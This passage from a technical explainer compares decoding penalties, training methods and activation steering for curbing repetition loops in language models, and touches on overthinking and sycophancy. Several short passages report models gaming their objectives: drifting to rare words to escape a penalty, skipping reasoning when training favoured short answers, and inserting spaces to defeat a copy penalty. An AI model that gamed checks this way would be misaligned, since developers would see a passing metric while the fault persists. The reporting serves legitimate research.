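Developers can avoid this risk by compressing the model first and training it against loops afterwards, as Lee and colleagues did. Training on about 4,000 pairs of looping and normal continuations reduced repetition nearly as much as training on their full set of 12,000. Their pairwise method, RePAIR, lowered the share of degenerate texts from 7.3% to 2.2% on a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, while two older methods, unlikelihood training and DITTO, lowered it only to about 5%. On a pruned Llama-2-13B, which rarely looped, RePAIR halved the rate from 1.1%, while unlikelihood training raised it to 1.5% and DITTO to 1.3%.

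### Whether a model can learn around a penalty

Developers can also penalize repetition in the training objective. Fan, Ma and Li argue in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2027, released in July 2026) that this backfires because the model learns to satisfy the penalty without losing its tendency to loop. They say that in their experiments the model moved to rare words, which a penalty based on word frequency does not catch, and that its text became fragmented. This is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal because they give no measurements.

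Their data concern a method that keeps the penalty out of the training objective. The method compares how often the model uses a token with how often the token occurs in the training text. A word that should appear once in 100 tokens but has appeared ten times would have its probability multiplied by 0.23. During training, the method collects these corrections into a fixed adjustment to each token's logit. Training cannot optimise against this adjustment because it does not affect the gradient, which determines how the weights change.

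To test it, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Wikipedia text for 12,000 steps, until it gave nearly the same output to each prompt every time. They then trained it for about 3,000 more steps, with and without the adjustment. Without it, 7.3% of the word pairs in the output were repeats, compared with none under the strongest version of the adjustment.

The test used four prompts and one random seed, so a single looping output could account for most of the 7.3%. The adjustment also stays fixed during generation, so it can discourage words that the model overuses in general but cannot react to a particular loop.

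There is better evidence that models exploit objectives in other ways. Zhang and colleagues' byte-level model, for example, learned to skip most of its reasoning because the training pairs favoured short answers. Unlikelihood training, however, sharply reduced repetition while making the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A wholesale move to rare words would have made it much worse. FTPO leaves the model less to exploit because the preference term in its objective falls to zero once a better token has a sufficient lead.

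A model can also get around a decoding penalty, without any training. When DRY penalised exact copies of a note, Chen and Wang's models inserted extra spaces that broke the match.

### Control, cost and access

The two routes also differ in who can use them and how easily they can change course.

| | Decoding penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing it | Change a setting | Restore the old weights or remove an adapter |
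| Control per request | Yes, if the software offers the setting | Only by switching between models or adapters |
| Inspection | A short formula | Tests of behaviour, or analysis of the weights |
| Cost | Usually up to about 5% more time per token | Hours of GPU time for each new version of a model |
| Who can apply it | Users of local models, and API customers if the provider allows it | Anyone with the weights, the data and suitable hardware |

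Even a short, readable formula can have effects that surprise people. For example, the multiplicative penalty's effect depends on where the logits' zero point lies, which is arbitrary.

Even Liquid AI, which promotes training models not to loop, tells developers in its general documentation to try cheaper measures before fine-tuning. These include changing the prompt and using constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model may produce.

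A third option, activation steering, changes the model's internal state during generation without changing its weights. Nguyen and colleagues had a pruned model continue the same text many times, then computed the difference between its average internal state in the runs that finished and in those that never did. Adding this difference to the model's state pushes it towards finishing. They report that this improved accuracy and reduced repetition across six reasoning models. A user can switch steering off as easily as a penalty, but using it requires access to the model's internal states, which ordinary API customers do not have.

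### What developers recommend

Pipis and colleagues say that most providers of reasoning models recommend a minimum temperature to avoid loops, and cite the Hugging Face pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. *AIDABench*, a data-analysis benchmark published in March 2026, lists the settings it used for several models, based on their providers' recommendations. Top-k in the table limits sampling to the k most probable tokens.

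| Model | Temperature | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 1.0 | top-p 0.95, top-k 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.0 | top-p 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | no effect | no effect |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.0 | provider's defaults |

The list includes no repetition penalties. Newer models have since replaced several of the listed models, and their settings may differ. The table includes a temperature of 0, which means greedy decoding, so a minimum temperature was never universal.

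Penalties are still common for small models and in general-purpose software, as the settings from Liquid AI and Ollama show. OpenAI's developer guide describes them as optional.

Users cannot fix loops by changing the temperature when a thinking mode ignores the sampling settings, as in DeepSeek-V3.2. They depend on the provider's training and any decoding rules it applies.

### Why repetition is an easy case

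Repetition is unusually easy to study and fix because a short program can detect most verbatim loops. FTPO depends on such a program to find its training examples. The model can supply the alternatives, because almost any sensible token is better than another copy. People also largely agree that repeating a sentence 1,000 times is a fault, unless someone asked for it.

A low loop count can be misleading. When *ShortOPD* (2026) removed up to 12 layers from a model, repetition increased. When it removed more, repetition fell sharply because the text had become too incoherent to form loops.

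Some of the practical lessons should hold for other faults. Developers can always compare models under the same decoding settings, test a trained fix again after compression, and check the text a model generates as well as its probabilities. The low failure rates after training are less likely to carry over, because they depend on detection that is accurate and takes little compute.

Overthinking is closely related to looping but harder to detect. Lotfi and colleagues counted an error as overthinking if the model reached the right answer and then failed to commit to it. A simple text match can't establish this, so they labelled some errors by hand, adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time, and used it to label the rest. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 3-bit quantization increased these errors on MATH-500 from 19 to 139.

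A decoding patch still helped, because certain words are typical of overthinking. Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of 50 tokens such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", whether or not they had appeared before. Across several small-model versions and benchmarks, this shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average and maintained or improved average accuracy. In the 3-bit model, it removed up to 58% of the overthinking errors. Penalising 50 random tokens had no consistent effect.

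In Sukthanker and colleagues' test, a similar penalty worked slightly better than a repetition penalty on the 16-bit model, with a best score of 79.0% compared with 77.1%. On the 2-bit model, it did much worse, at 52.7% compared with 63.4%.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs, is harder still. Wang and colleagues found that it typically involved 62 neurons, compared with 34 for repetition. Fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered their sycophancy score to 0.33, compared with 0.65 after fine-tuning in its favour, but building the training examples required knowing which answers were true. A penalty based only on earlier tokens cannot distinguish sycophantic answers from correct ones, because a sycophantic answer need not contain any typical words, and the same sentence can be sycophantic when the user is wrong and correct when the user is right.
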